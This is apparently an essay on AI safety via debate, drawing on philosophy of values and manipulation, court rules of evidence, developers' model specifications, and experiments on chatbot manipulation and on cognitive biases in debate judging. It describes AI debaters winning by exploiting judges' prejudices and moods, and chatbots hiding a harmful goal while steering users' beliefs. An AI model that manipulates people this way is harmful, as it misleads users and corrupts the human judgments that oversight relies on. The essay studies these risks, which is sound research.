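In 1971 Harry Frankfurt suggested a different way to decide which of a person's desires are most truly their own. People have desires about their desires, and he used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, he held that every person has second-order volitions, and he called a creature without any a "wanton", which "does not care about his will". He illustrated this with three addicts who all crave a drug. The unwilling addict wishes the craving would not move him to act, the willing addict is content to have it, and the wanton addict has no opinion about it.

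We can sort judges in the same way. One judge notices that the word "drinking" has made them harsher and wishes it had not. Frankfurt would say that this judge acted on a harshness they did not want to act on. Another notices the same effect and is pleased. A judge who never considers whether they want the word to affect them this way is something like a wanton, at least for that verdict.

The account is easy to apply because it requires no theory of ethics or long reflection, but it counts too many reactions as considered values. The judge who is pleased to be harsh on drinkers meets its standard without having thought about whether the harshness is fair, and Frankfurt himself said that a second-order volition need not express a moral view. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so it isn't clear why they should represent the whole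 person. Somebody might be ashamed of their pity because they grew up among people who despised it. Endorsement shows which reactions a judge accepts as their own, but these can include prejudices.

### Better-informed versions of ourselves

Other philosophers have asked what a person would want if they knew more. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A judge who dislikes drinkers because of one violent uncle might lose the dislike after recalling often enough that the uncle was not typical, but if the dislike persisted, Brandt would not have called it irrational.

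Peter Railton added an adviser, who is a fully rational and fully informed version of you. On his view, as stated in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025), something is good for you if this adviser would want the actual you to desire it. What the adviser wants for themselves can be a poor guide, because they know things you don't. An adviser who knew every street in the city would have no use for a map, but would want you to carry one. Michael Smith used a similar adviser to explain what a person has reason to do. His adviser also reasons well, which includes making scattered desires more coherent, and Smith expected that fully rational people would come to have the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

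These accounts explain ordinary mistakes well, such as choosing Bali and forgetting about the passport. They have more trouble when the person doesn't know what it is like to live a certain life. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is "unworkable". To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know both from the inside. Some lives can be known only by living them, and having lived one may prevent a person from experiencing another as a newcomer would. The adviser would therefore need to live one life, forget it, live the next, and then somehow recover all the memories and weigh them together. Sobel also raises the possibility that an adviser used to such a perfect existence would conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

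*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses Sobel's objections in relation to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. One contributor to the discussion replies that the gloomy adviser makes a familiar human mistake by measuring the ordinary life as a loss from the adviser's own position, and that designers could leave this habit out. Another thinks the adviser would recommend improving the ordinary life rather than ending it. These are decent answers to the worry about death. On experience, the first contributor says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think it an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want this to count in favour of giving him any. This seems right, but it creates a new problem for the adviser. A judge who had once been dependent on alcohol would know something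 important about how much choice a drinker had, but might also excuse too much. Full information doesn't settle whether the experience has improved the judge's assessment or made it too lenient.

Connie Rosati questions the authority of a fully informed adviser. According to Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, she holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that someone who knew every fact about every possible life might have changed so much that their advice would be like a stranger's. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, examines a version in which Rosati complains that full information accounts identify people with their present motives, whereas people can have ideals of who to be that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers that ideals are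 themselves among a person's motives, so the adviser can take them into account. This answers the complaint as stated but does not explain why I should defer to my adviser if all that knowledge has changed the ideals as well.

### The answer debate is supposed to reach

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use reflective equilibrium to define the right answer to a question that people cannot answer reliably on their own. The right answer is the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases, had all the knowledge in the world, and could think for as long as they liked. Debate is an attempt to approximate that answer.

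Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, but the unlimited knowledge makes it look at least as much like Railton's adviser, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to it too. Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for human beings. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is a perfectly rational being inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If Sugden is right, removing the errors produces an answer rather than uncovering one that was already there, and a different way of removing them might produce a different answer.

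They want to combine fast and slow judgment, not replace intuition with calculation, and they expect a person's direct answers to come mostly from fast judgment. They would count an AI system as aligned on questions where people would still disagree at equilibrium if it recognised the disagreement and chose something reasonable either way, or left the matter for people to discuss further.

Nobody can check a verdict against the judge's equilibrium, because nobody has access to it and it may not exist. But a judge can put a value under some of the same pressures on a small scale.

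### Three tests a judge could apply

A judge could check whether they still hold the value after a night's delay, when the case is reversed, and after being told why the debater invoked it. These tests don't require a theory of ethics, and the liver case shows roughly what each can do.

The delay is a simple version of Rawls's demand for stability, and the Athenians used it by accident at Mytilene. Suppose that on the day of the debate the judge had read about a drunk driver who killed a child, and wanted the man with the ruined liver at the bottom of the list. By the next morning the judge's anger at the driver has faded, and the judge no longer wants that. The judge still thinks the woman should come first, since the patients are otherwise equal and only the man brought his illness on himself.

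A delay therefore removes the effect of moods well, but it does little against settled prejudice, such as a judge's thirty-year dislike of drinkers. If outrage is sometimes accurate, a delay can also remove reactions that should count, so a judge who has cooled down should ask whether they have learned anything or merely stopped caring. Delaying every verdict would be impractical, but developers could ask a sample of judges to decide again the next day, then give less weight in training to the kinds of appeal whose effect had worn off.

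For the reversed case, the opponent keeps the value and changes who is harmed by applying it. A climber who ignored an avalanche warning now needs the last intensive-care bed, and a patient with pneumonia needs it equally. If people should bear the consequences of their own choices, the climber should wait. A judge who finds this harsh and would not hold the avalanche against her has to explain how the drinker's case differs. Both made their choices repeatedly, since the climber goes up every winter. Perhaps the judge thinks that climbing is admirable and drinking is not. Somebody could defend that view about which risks deserve respect, but it is much more contestable than the debater's stated principle, and the debater never argued for it. A judge who finds no difference that they would also apply elsewhere has to weaken the principle or accept the harsh result for the climber.

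It is better for the opponent to do the reversing with people in whom the judge has no stake, because asking the judge to imagine their own brother as the drinker would bring back the partiality that Rawls wanted to exclude. Rawls also kept hypothetical cases out of his evidence and preferred familiar problems that people had been able to reflect on. An awkward answer about the climber is thus a reason to re-examine the principle but does not refute it, and the other debater should be free to argue that the cases differ.

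The remaining test, which draws on Frankfurt and Brandt, is whether the judge wants to be moved by a reaction after learning what triggers it. Suppose the opponent accurately says that the debater brought up responsibility because earlier judges had ranked patients lower whenever a file mentioned drinking, even if the drinking had nothing to do with the disease. This judge does not want to react that way, because a patient with an inherited disease who also drinks should not be ranked lower for drinking. But the man in this case did destroy his liver by drinking, so the argument about responsibility still has some force.

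After all this, the judge holds only that responsibility for an illness may break a tie between patients who are otherwise equal, which is narrower than the value the debater appealed to. The woman still comes first, but a debater could no longer use the value against a drinker who would gain ten more years from the liver than his rival, as the original slogan would have allowed.

The disclosure has to be specific to be of any use. It is true of every argument in a debate, including the sound ones, that the debater made it in order to win. The judge needs to know what the appeal's effect depends on. Nor does an unflattering origin refute a value. A judge may have learned from overbearing parents that promises matter, and promises do matter. And a judge who hears that their dislike of drinkers is deciding the case, and says "good", has passed with the dislike intact. For that judge the reversed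 case is probably the only one of the tests that will help. (Whether the debater who relied on the dislike was manipulating the judge is a further question.)

### Huckleberry Finn

These tests favour values that are stable and that the judge can defend. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes a boy whose stable, defensible value is the wrong one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he is helping to take the property of Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. When Jim adds that he will have his children stolen if their owner won't sell them, Huck is shocked. He decides to report Jim and at once feels "easy, and happy, and light as a feather". As he sets off for the shore, Jim calls after him that he is the only friend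 Jim has. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop Huck and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says "He's white" and despises himself for his weakness.

Bennett's main observation is that the reasons are all on one side. Huck's conscience supplies arguments about property, honesty and ingratitude, and the only thing against them is that Jim's words made him feel sick. Bennett calls such feelings "sympathy" and insists that they are not moral judgments. Huck never thinks that he ought to help Jim, and he believes he is doing wrong when he helps him.

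If Huck were the judge, his belief that stealing is wrong, and that helping Jim is stealing, would survive a night's delay, since he has held it all his life and it troubles him again later in the book. It would also survive reversing the case, since he would object if somebody took his own property. If a debater told him that the appeal to property works on him because of his upbringing, he would answer, as he more or less does in the novel, that his upbringing should have started sooner. His sympathy for Jim does much worse, because he is upset and hesitant, can't defend it, and wishes he did not have it. Rawls's filter would remove it, and by Frankfurt's account it is the feeling Huck does not want to act on, so a judge who followed these tests would send Jim back to slavery.

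Bennett gives a second example to show that principle can override sympathy. Heinrich Himmler told his SS generals that killing Jews was hard on decent men, and praised them for remaining decent while they did it. He regarded his own revulsion as a burden that duty required him to bear. His unreflective reaction was right, but he gave a settled principle authority over it.

The objection is harder to answer if Huck's reaction was more than a feeling. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, and Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, calls it inverse akrasia when the act is right. She thinks Bennett makes Huck merely soft-hearted, so that he does right by accident. On her reading, weeks of talking with Jim have led Huck to see, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person like himself. Huck can't hand Jim over for the same reason that doing so would be wrong, so he acts for the right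 reason without knowing that it is one. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) make the same point against theories that identify a person's real self with reflective reason or higher-order volitions. They propose looking at the whole personality, and at how deep the beliefs and desires behind an act go and how little they conflict with the rest. By that standard, a reaction that a judge disowns could be more truly the judge's than the principle the judge recites.

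If Arpaly is right, a debater who described Jim's gratitude to Huck would be drawing Huck's attention to a reason he already responds to but can't put into words, rather than playing on his feelings.

### Reactions as evidence

A defender of reflection can accept most of this and reply that the mistake was to ignore the reaction. A feeling that conflicts with a principle is evidence that something may be wrong with the principle, and it should be considered in reflection. Bennett largely agrees. He thinks Huck should have checked his principles against his sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when he watched a man die in a gas attack and could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett does not give his sympathies "a blank cheque". For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still let the doctor examine the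 child.

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* suggests keeping all judgments at the start instead of filtering them, and treating the reasons for distrusting some of them as further beliefs, open to revision like the rest. A judge would then keep a reaction but note that they were upset or unsure.

The reply also has to be something a judge can act on. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post praising Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, takes up the book's distinction between an account of rationality and an instruction manual. A person may do better to go against their best judgment, but no manual can include that as an instruction, because nobody can follow it. A judge can follow the tests, so they belong in a manual, as does the advice that a judge who feels sick at a conclusion they accept should stop and find out why before voting.

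This advice could have worked for Huck, because there was an argument he hadn't considered. He reasoned alone, and every argument he thought of supported his conscience, much as a judge in consultancy hears only one adviser. Bennett notes that it never occurs to Huck that a person cannot be owned and so cannot be stolen, which an opposing debater could have told him in a sentence. The idea was within his reach. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Missouri bordered a free state, that abolitionists regularly crossed the river, and that Huck worries about people calling him one. Also, when Huck reversed the case, he imagined himself only in the owner's place. If he had weighed Jim's interest as if it were his own, as Rawls's competent judge must, he would have had to imagine belonging to Miss Watson.

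But Clarke then shows that Huck's sympathies are poor evidence. When Jim talks of rescuing his children, Huck feels for the man who owns them, not for the children. Later, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from the cabin where he is held prisoner, but they keep him there for three weeks to act out an adventure story. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick worked. When Jim gives up his chance of escape so that a doctor can treat Tom, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside", which lets him admire Jim while still accepting slavery. The upbringing that produced Huck's principles also shaped his feelings, so his feelings are not an independent check on those principles. Clarke adds that psychologists such as Paul Bloom have found ordinary empathy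 to be similarly parochial.

Clarke also doubts that anybody can tell what Huck's reluctance was a response to. Perhaps he had seen that Jim was a person, or perhaps he only felt that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. Either would explain why he lied to the men in the boat. A judge who is reluctant to accept a conclusion is often in the same position, and two debaters will offer rival accounts of what the judge has noticed. In the liver case, the opponent might mention that the drinker has been sober for two years and has a daughter of nine. If the judge now feels reluctant to put him second, the sobriety may have raised a fair question about how long past choices should count against a person. But the reluctance may be due entirely to the daughter, and the woman may have children whom nobody mentioned.

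The reply succeeds against the practice of discarding reactions and gives the judge something useful to do with them, but it leaves open how much weight a reaction deserves once every attempt to explain it has failed. Bennett offers no rule for this, and there may not be one. A reasonable policy would be to let an unexplained reaction delay a verdict and prompt another round of argument, but not decide the debate, because a debater could too easily provoke one. Irving and Askell likewise think that waiting and gathering more data is usually a safe response to a decision that might be catastrophic. That option is open to a hospital revising its rules, but not to a surgeon who must transplant a donated liver before it deteriorates.

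Even this depends on the judge having the reaction. Bennett's remaining example is Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian, who argued carefully that sinners deserve eternal torture and that the saved will rejoice to see it. Edwards seems to have felt little pity that might have made him doubt his argument. As a judge he would have been intelligent, consistent and calm, and his values could have passed every test here and still been wrong.

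## What separates exploiting a judge from giving a reason

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks on persuasion taught speakers little except how to put jurors into a useful frame of mind. He thinks it wrong to move a juror to anger, envy or pity, and says "one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it". The Areopagus, an old Athenian court, forbade litigants to raise irrelevant matters, and Aristotle calls this sound law.

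Comparing a swayed judge to a warped ruler works best for a passing mood. A juror who is furious about something else this morning would have judged correctly yesterday and will do so again tomorrow. The comparison fits prejudice less well, because a prejudiced juror's judgment was distorted before anyone spoke, and the litigant only has to take advantage of the distortion. A debater who appeals to what the judge sincerely cares about seems to be using the judge's judgment for its proper purpose, though on a question of value there may be no independent standard to check it against.

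Aristotle accepted arguments that rely on what hearers already think. He preferred the enthymeme, a short argument that leaves out a premise the hearers can supply. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, since everybody knows the prize is a crown. A debater who relies on a judge's value without stating it also leaves out a premise, and so does one who uses coded language. An unstated premise therefore can't be what makes an appeal exploitative, so we have to look at what the hearer supplies and how it affects the verdict.

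### Three appeals against a hostel

Suppose a farm wants to turn an empty hotel into a hostel for sixty seasonal workers, most of them from abroad, and the town council asks a debate system whether it should give permission. The debater arguing against the hostel could make any of these appeals:

- The judge has believed for years, and would still believe on reflection, that a council should consult people before it changes their street. The debater points out that the neighbours had four days' notice.
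- The judge distrusts foreigners. The debater works the surnames of the first twenty workers into an argument about parking, where they make no difference.
- The town's football team lost a final last night and the judge is still irritable. The debater opens by commiserating about the match at some length, because irritable judges turn down more applications.

Even if each appeal raised the debater's chance of winning by the same amount, most people would accept the point about consultation and object to the appeals involving surnames and football. A good account of manipulation should explain this difference.

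### Bypassing reason

A common answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, but if the bypassing had to be complete, guilt trips and nagging would not count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates bypassing with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, where a message too brief to notice makes you buy a drink, and almost nothing in ordinary life works like that.

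The surnames would not bypass the judge's reasoning either. The judge infers from them that the residents would be foreign, and concludes that the hostel would cause trouble because he or she believes that foreigners cause trouble. The judge is reasoning, but from a bad premise. Even the irritable judge reads the arguments and only weighs the risks more heavily than usual.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) examines weaker versions of the idea, in which the manipulator subverts reason without bypassing it. Subversion might mean active interference, which puts people into a state where they can't think properly. Gorin's example is a group of officials who use a compliant press to frighten the public before they introduce a security bill. The football remark is interference if it keeps the judge irritable. The surnames are harder to classify this way, because the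 distrust was already there.

Manipulators often exploit a weakness that they did not cause. Gorin imagines a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on every possible treatment. The doctor thinks one treatment would be futile, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. To cover such cases, Gorin considers defining subversion as preventing reason from performing its function, which is to serve the person's own ends, given their beliefs, values and preferences.

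This version gives different results for different judges. The surnames work against a judge's aim of treating all applicants alike. But if the judge wants fewer foreigners in the town, the surnames serve that aim, so the debater hasn't subverted anything.

Gorin rejects this version too, because of a case about two cousins. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias and left Jacques able to deliberate calmly, yet he surely manipulated him. One could reply that Jacques started from bad premises, and that reasoning is supposed to track the reasons there really are. Gorin maintains that manipulation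 is possible on every reading, and that a person can manipulate using only good reasons or sound arguments. The reply would also be hard to use in debate, since we would have to know whether a judge's value was correct before we could tell whether appealing to it was manipulation.

If Gorin is right, even the appeal to consultation might be manipulative. The debater mentions the four days' notice because it helps them win, and would have mentioned anything else that helped as much. But James's purpose was against Jacques's interests, and Jacques presumably didn't know about it, whereas a debate judge knows that both debaters want to win. The case of James and Jacques also shows that whether the speaker is a manipulator is a separate question from whether the listener has received a good reason. Someone who only wanted to know whether Jacques should have become an atheist could ignore the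 inheritance. When a verdict will help train a model, it is more useful to assess the quality of the reason than the debater's motive, because the motive is the same in every debate.

### Whose standards?

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate norms for what people should believe, want and feel. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and grants that it avoids counterexamples that had undermined rival accounts, but argues that it still fails.

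Noggle meant the norms the manipulator accepts, not the target's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, therefore discusses his account as one centred on the influencer. This makes sense if we are assessing a person's character. Somebody who sincerely thinks that nationality is a reason to refuse a hostel, and argues that way, is prejudiced but isn't tricking anyone. The result is awkward in debate, because the same list of surnames would be manipulation from a debater that thought them irrelevant and honest advocacy from one that shared the prejudice. An AI debater may have no view on the matter, and may list surnames only because listing them won in training.

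We can keep the idea of a standard but use the judge's own. The football remark is then manipulation for nearly every judge, since hardly anyone thinks a lost match is a reason to refuse planning permission. The point about consultation is legitimate. Mentioning the surnames is manipulation if the judge is ashamed of distrusting foreigners but not if the judge is content to distrust them, so we get the same unwelcome split as before.

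If we use the correct standards instead, whatever the judge thinks, the surnames are manipulation for both judges, which is the result most of us want. But then somebody has to establish what the correct standards are, and people often debate values because they disagree about that.

The philosopher Michael Klenk has suggested that manipulators are careless, in that they want their influence to work but don't choose it to show the other person a reason. This fits uncomfortably well with a debater trained only to win, because the same process leads it to both the notice period and the surnames. This is a good criticism of how the debater learned to argue, but it is less helpful to a judge who has the transcript and needs to know which of the two to disregard.

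### Hidden influence and the disclosure test

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. A judge would take the football remark for small talk, and might not notice the purpose of the surnames in a paragraph about parking. The appeal to consultation is open. The definition matches our reactions to these cases better than the other accounts do, but it leaves out manipulation done openly. A debater who says outright that the workers are foreign and that the judge doesn't want them here hides nothing. Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, notes that peer pressure and nagging are also hard to miss.

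He also quotes a more precise idea from Alan Strudler, who describes a form of manipulation in which a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests asking what would happen if the judge found out. If the judge learned that the commiseration was meant to keep them irritable, it would probably stop working or even backfire. But the neighbours would still have had only four days' notice, even if the judge learned that the debater mentioned it because the judge cares about consultation.

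Anthropic wants its Claude models to apply a similar test to themselves. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the character and conduct the company is aiming for, treats it as a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. The document offers this as a heuristic, and it can't be more than that, because a judge who is content to distrust foreigners won't be upset to learn why the surnames were there. Another judge might resent finding out that a debater had studied their opinions at all, even though everything the debater said was true and relevant.

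Disclosure can weaken an influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some used an interface that labelled the chatbot's tactics and revealed its hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no labels.

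But the chatbot was manipulating everyone in the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether people who have seen such warnings will still respond to a good argument. Those who saw the labels also thought the chatbot was less reliable and less well-intentioned, so general distrust may explain part of the difference. Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that disclosure alone is unreliable. Some people recognise manipulation but don't change their behaviour, while others feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

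In a debate, the opponent would have to make the disclosure, but it also wants to win, so it has a reason to call the point about consultation a trick. The judge should therefore ask the opponent for a specific claim, such as that the surnames have nothing to do with parking, and check it against the transcript.

A judge's mood will inevitably have some influence, but this doesn't entitle a debater to manipulate it. Noggle uses an analogy to answer a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people's choices. You will inevitably bump into people on a crowded underground train, but that doesn't entitle you to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for his job interview.

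### What trial courts exclude

Courts have had to apply these distinctions. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as confusion, delay and unfair prejudice. The advisory committee's note defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages someone's case. A judge can also apply the rule without considering the lawyer's intentions, which makes it easier to apply to an AI debater than Noggle's account is.

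In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court considered how much a jury should hear about a defendant's past. Johnny Lynn Old Chief faced charges of assault with a dangerous weapon and of possessing a gun after a felony conviction. The earlier felony was an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief offered to admit that he had a conviction of the relevant kind, so the jurors would not need to learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused the offer, and the trial court let the jury see the record.

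The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial court should have accepted the admission. The admission proved everything the gun charge required about the defendant's past, so naming the crime added only the risk that jurors would convict him for being a violent man. The dissenters thought an instruction to the jury would have been enough protection.

The majority reached this result by comparing the disputed evidence with another way of proving the same thing, and a debate judge can make the same comparison. Perhaps the workers' nationality matters because some of them can't read the fire notices. The debater can then say that the hostel will need notices in other languages, after which the surnames add nothing to the argument. If the debater can't find a replacement like this, the surnames probably had no bearing on the hostel. The four days' notice is itself the debater's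 point about the hostel, so it needs no replacement.

The Court did not want to reduce trials to a series of bare admissions. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that prosecutors may normally choose how to prove their case, and that they may legitimately want to show jurors that a guilty verdict would be "morally reasonable". Prosecutors may appeal to jurors' values, as long as those values don't replace the charge as the basis for the verdict.

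An appeal to a considered value can be as improper as an appeal to a prejudice if the value doesn't bear on the question. In *Viereck v. United States* (1943), a prosecutor told a wartime jury in his closing speech that the American people were relying on them for protection, as they relied on the men at the guns in Bataan. The defendant's alleged crime was leaving things out of the statements he had to file as a foreign agent. The Supreme Court condemned the speech as an appeal to passion and prejudice. Many of the jurors must have sincerely loved their country and would have said so on calm reflection, but their patriotism had no bearing on whether Viereck had filled in his forms honestly.

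Courts also restrict appeals to jurors' self-interest. A lawyer generally may not tell jurors that an award against their city will raise their own taxes, although a voter in a referendum may decide on that ground. Many courts forbid the "golden rule" argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place when they set damages. This lawyer wants jurors to treat one side's interests as their own, whereas Rawls wanted a competent judge to do so for every interest at stake.

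Aristotle contrasted the assembly with the courts. In the assembly, citizens decide about their own vital interests and can guard themselves against irrelevant talk. In court they decide other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants". A debate judge who is choosing a holiday is like the citizen in the assembly. A judge whose verdicts will train a model for other people to use is closer to a juror, and a debater should not be able to win by appealing to that judge's personal interests, such as their taxes.

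In court, the charge and the law largely settle what counts as a proper basis for the verdict, but in a debate about values, whoever words the question has to settle it. If the council asks whether the hostel complies with the planning rules, the judge's belief in consultation is relevant only to the extent that those rules require consultation. If it asks whether permission would be fair to everyone affected, the belief is clearly relevant, and so are the workers' interests.

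Someone must also enforce the limits on speeches. US prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so when a defence lawyer wins one by appealing to jurors' prejudice, as happened at the 1955 trial of Emmett Till's killers, the verdict stands. If a debate system keeps an improper win as training data, it also teaches the debater to repeat the tactic.

### The developers' rules

AI developers need rules of this kind for ordinary conversations, where there is usually no opponent to object. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to influence people through evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are "accurate and relevant".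 They rule out bribing people to believe things and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

All the facts in the hostel debate are accurate. The neighbours had four days' notice, the workers have those surnames, and the team lost. Relevance therefore has to distinguish the three appeals, and here it does so correctly. A prejudiced judge will think the surnames are relevant, but Askell and Carlsmith don't make relevance depend on the listener's opinion. The drawback is that Claude has to decide what is relevant, and on a disputed moral question this may amount to taking a side.

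OpenAI relies more on who the message is for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. On politics it goes further and bars content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A persuasive speech for a general audience is acceptable. (These rules come from the text of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to them, and describe mainly new guidance about teenagers and clarifications on other subjects.)

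One of OpenAI's examples comes close to an honest appeal to a judge's values. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is interested in AI policy, is thinking of voting for a certain candidate, and wants the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him information about the subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate, but it may not tailor a case against his candidate to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around this rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

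A rule against tailoring arguments to a particular listener is a sensible precaution for a public chatbot that can't tell who is typing. In a debate, the organisers know who the judge is, and a debater that could never appeal to that judge's belief in consultation, for example, would give worse advice. The rule also doesn't stop a speech for a general audience from exploiting a prejudice that most of the audience shares.

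To measure manipulation, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish it from rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They describe rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if it withstands the person's scrutiny. Manipulation circumvents or weakens people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. In their view, manipulation always does some harm as a process, even if it changes no one's mind, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, and they treat harmful outcomes separately.

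Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. A model argued for one side of a question while hiding its goal. In one condition the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting such tactics in debate transcripts might therefore reveal little about how many verdicts they changed. It is also unsafe to infer manipulation from changed minds, because, as the researchers point out, their measure includes the effect of ordinary persuasion. A debater's win rate has the same defect.

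Their definition treats the hostel case much as Anthropic's rule does, but it depends on the word "bias", while Anthropic's rule also includes "relevant". A judge who is content to distrust foreigners would call that distrust a value, so we need a standard from outside the judge to call it a bias, as we did with Noggle's account.

### Arguing an assigned side

Debaters in the original game choose their own answers, but experimenters often assign the answers instead. A debater assigned a side may have to argue for a conclusion it would otherwise reject, and it isn't obvious that it can do this while following the developers' rules.

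OpenAI's ban on agendas is not much of an obstacle to debate, because the side the assistant defends is not its own. OpenAI expects the assistant to write a one-sided case on request, for instance that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. Akbulut and colleagues gave even their control group cards that favoured one option, so they evidently don't regard one-sidedness alone as manipulation. Their model's position was objectionable partly because the model hid its goal, whereas a debate judge can know which side each debater has to defend.

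Askell and Carlsmith address the problem by distinguishing sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative if both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views, as in a persuasive essay a user has requested. Claude's honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can defend a position it doesn't hold without lying.

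The exemption depends on the judge knowing that the organisers assigned the sides, so the organisers have to disclose this. It should cover advocacy but not claims of fact. "The council should refuse permission" is advocacy, and the judge can treat it as such. "The neighbours had four days' notice" is a claim of fact that the judge may have no way to check, and if it is false, it can mislead even a judge who knows the speaker is performing. The American Bar Association's model rules make a similar distinction for trial lawyers, forbidding them to knowingly make false statements of fact to a court or to give a personal opinion at trial on the justness of a cause. Debaters could likewise state facts sincerely while arguing for a position they may not hold.

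Neither part of that rule would stop a debater from bringing up the surnames or the football, because everything it says about them is true and it expresses no opinion of its own. Knowing that a debater is only playing a part gives the judge good reason not to take its word for things, but doesn't make the judge any less irritable. The ban on exploiting biases must therefore apply to assigned debaters separately, even where they are exempt from the requirement to be sincere.

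An assigned debater can obey all of this if it is prepared to lose. A debater that chooses its side can look for a position it can defend with good reasons, but an assigned position sometimes has none. A reward for winning then encourages the debater to use whatever else the judge will respond to. If the neighbours had been given two months' notice and had no other complaint, the debater arguing against the hostel would have had only the surnames and the football left.

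## How far biases and moods move verdicts, and what corrects them

A debater who appealed only to judges' biases and moods, for example by mentioning surnames or football, might still win some verdicts. How many depends on how easily these appeals sway judges, and on whether the opponent, the rules or the judges themselves can undo the effect. Researchers have measured some of this, mostly on questions with known answers.

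### Style and evidence in detective stories

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. Both could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. Each spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to accuse, and finally to rebut.

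The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, each designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The styles were anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear early; length; technical-sounding language that adds no substance; and fallacies such as the false dilemma. In some versions the culprit's accuser used the style, and in others the opponent did. Including one plain debate for each story, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the real culprit.

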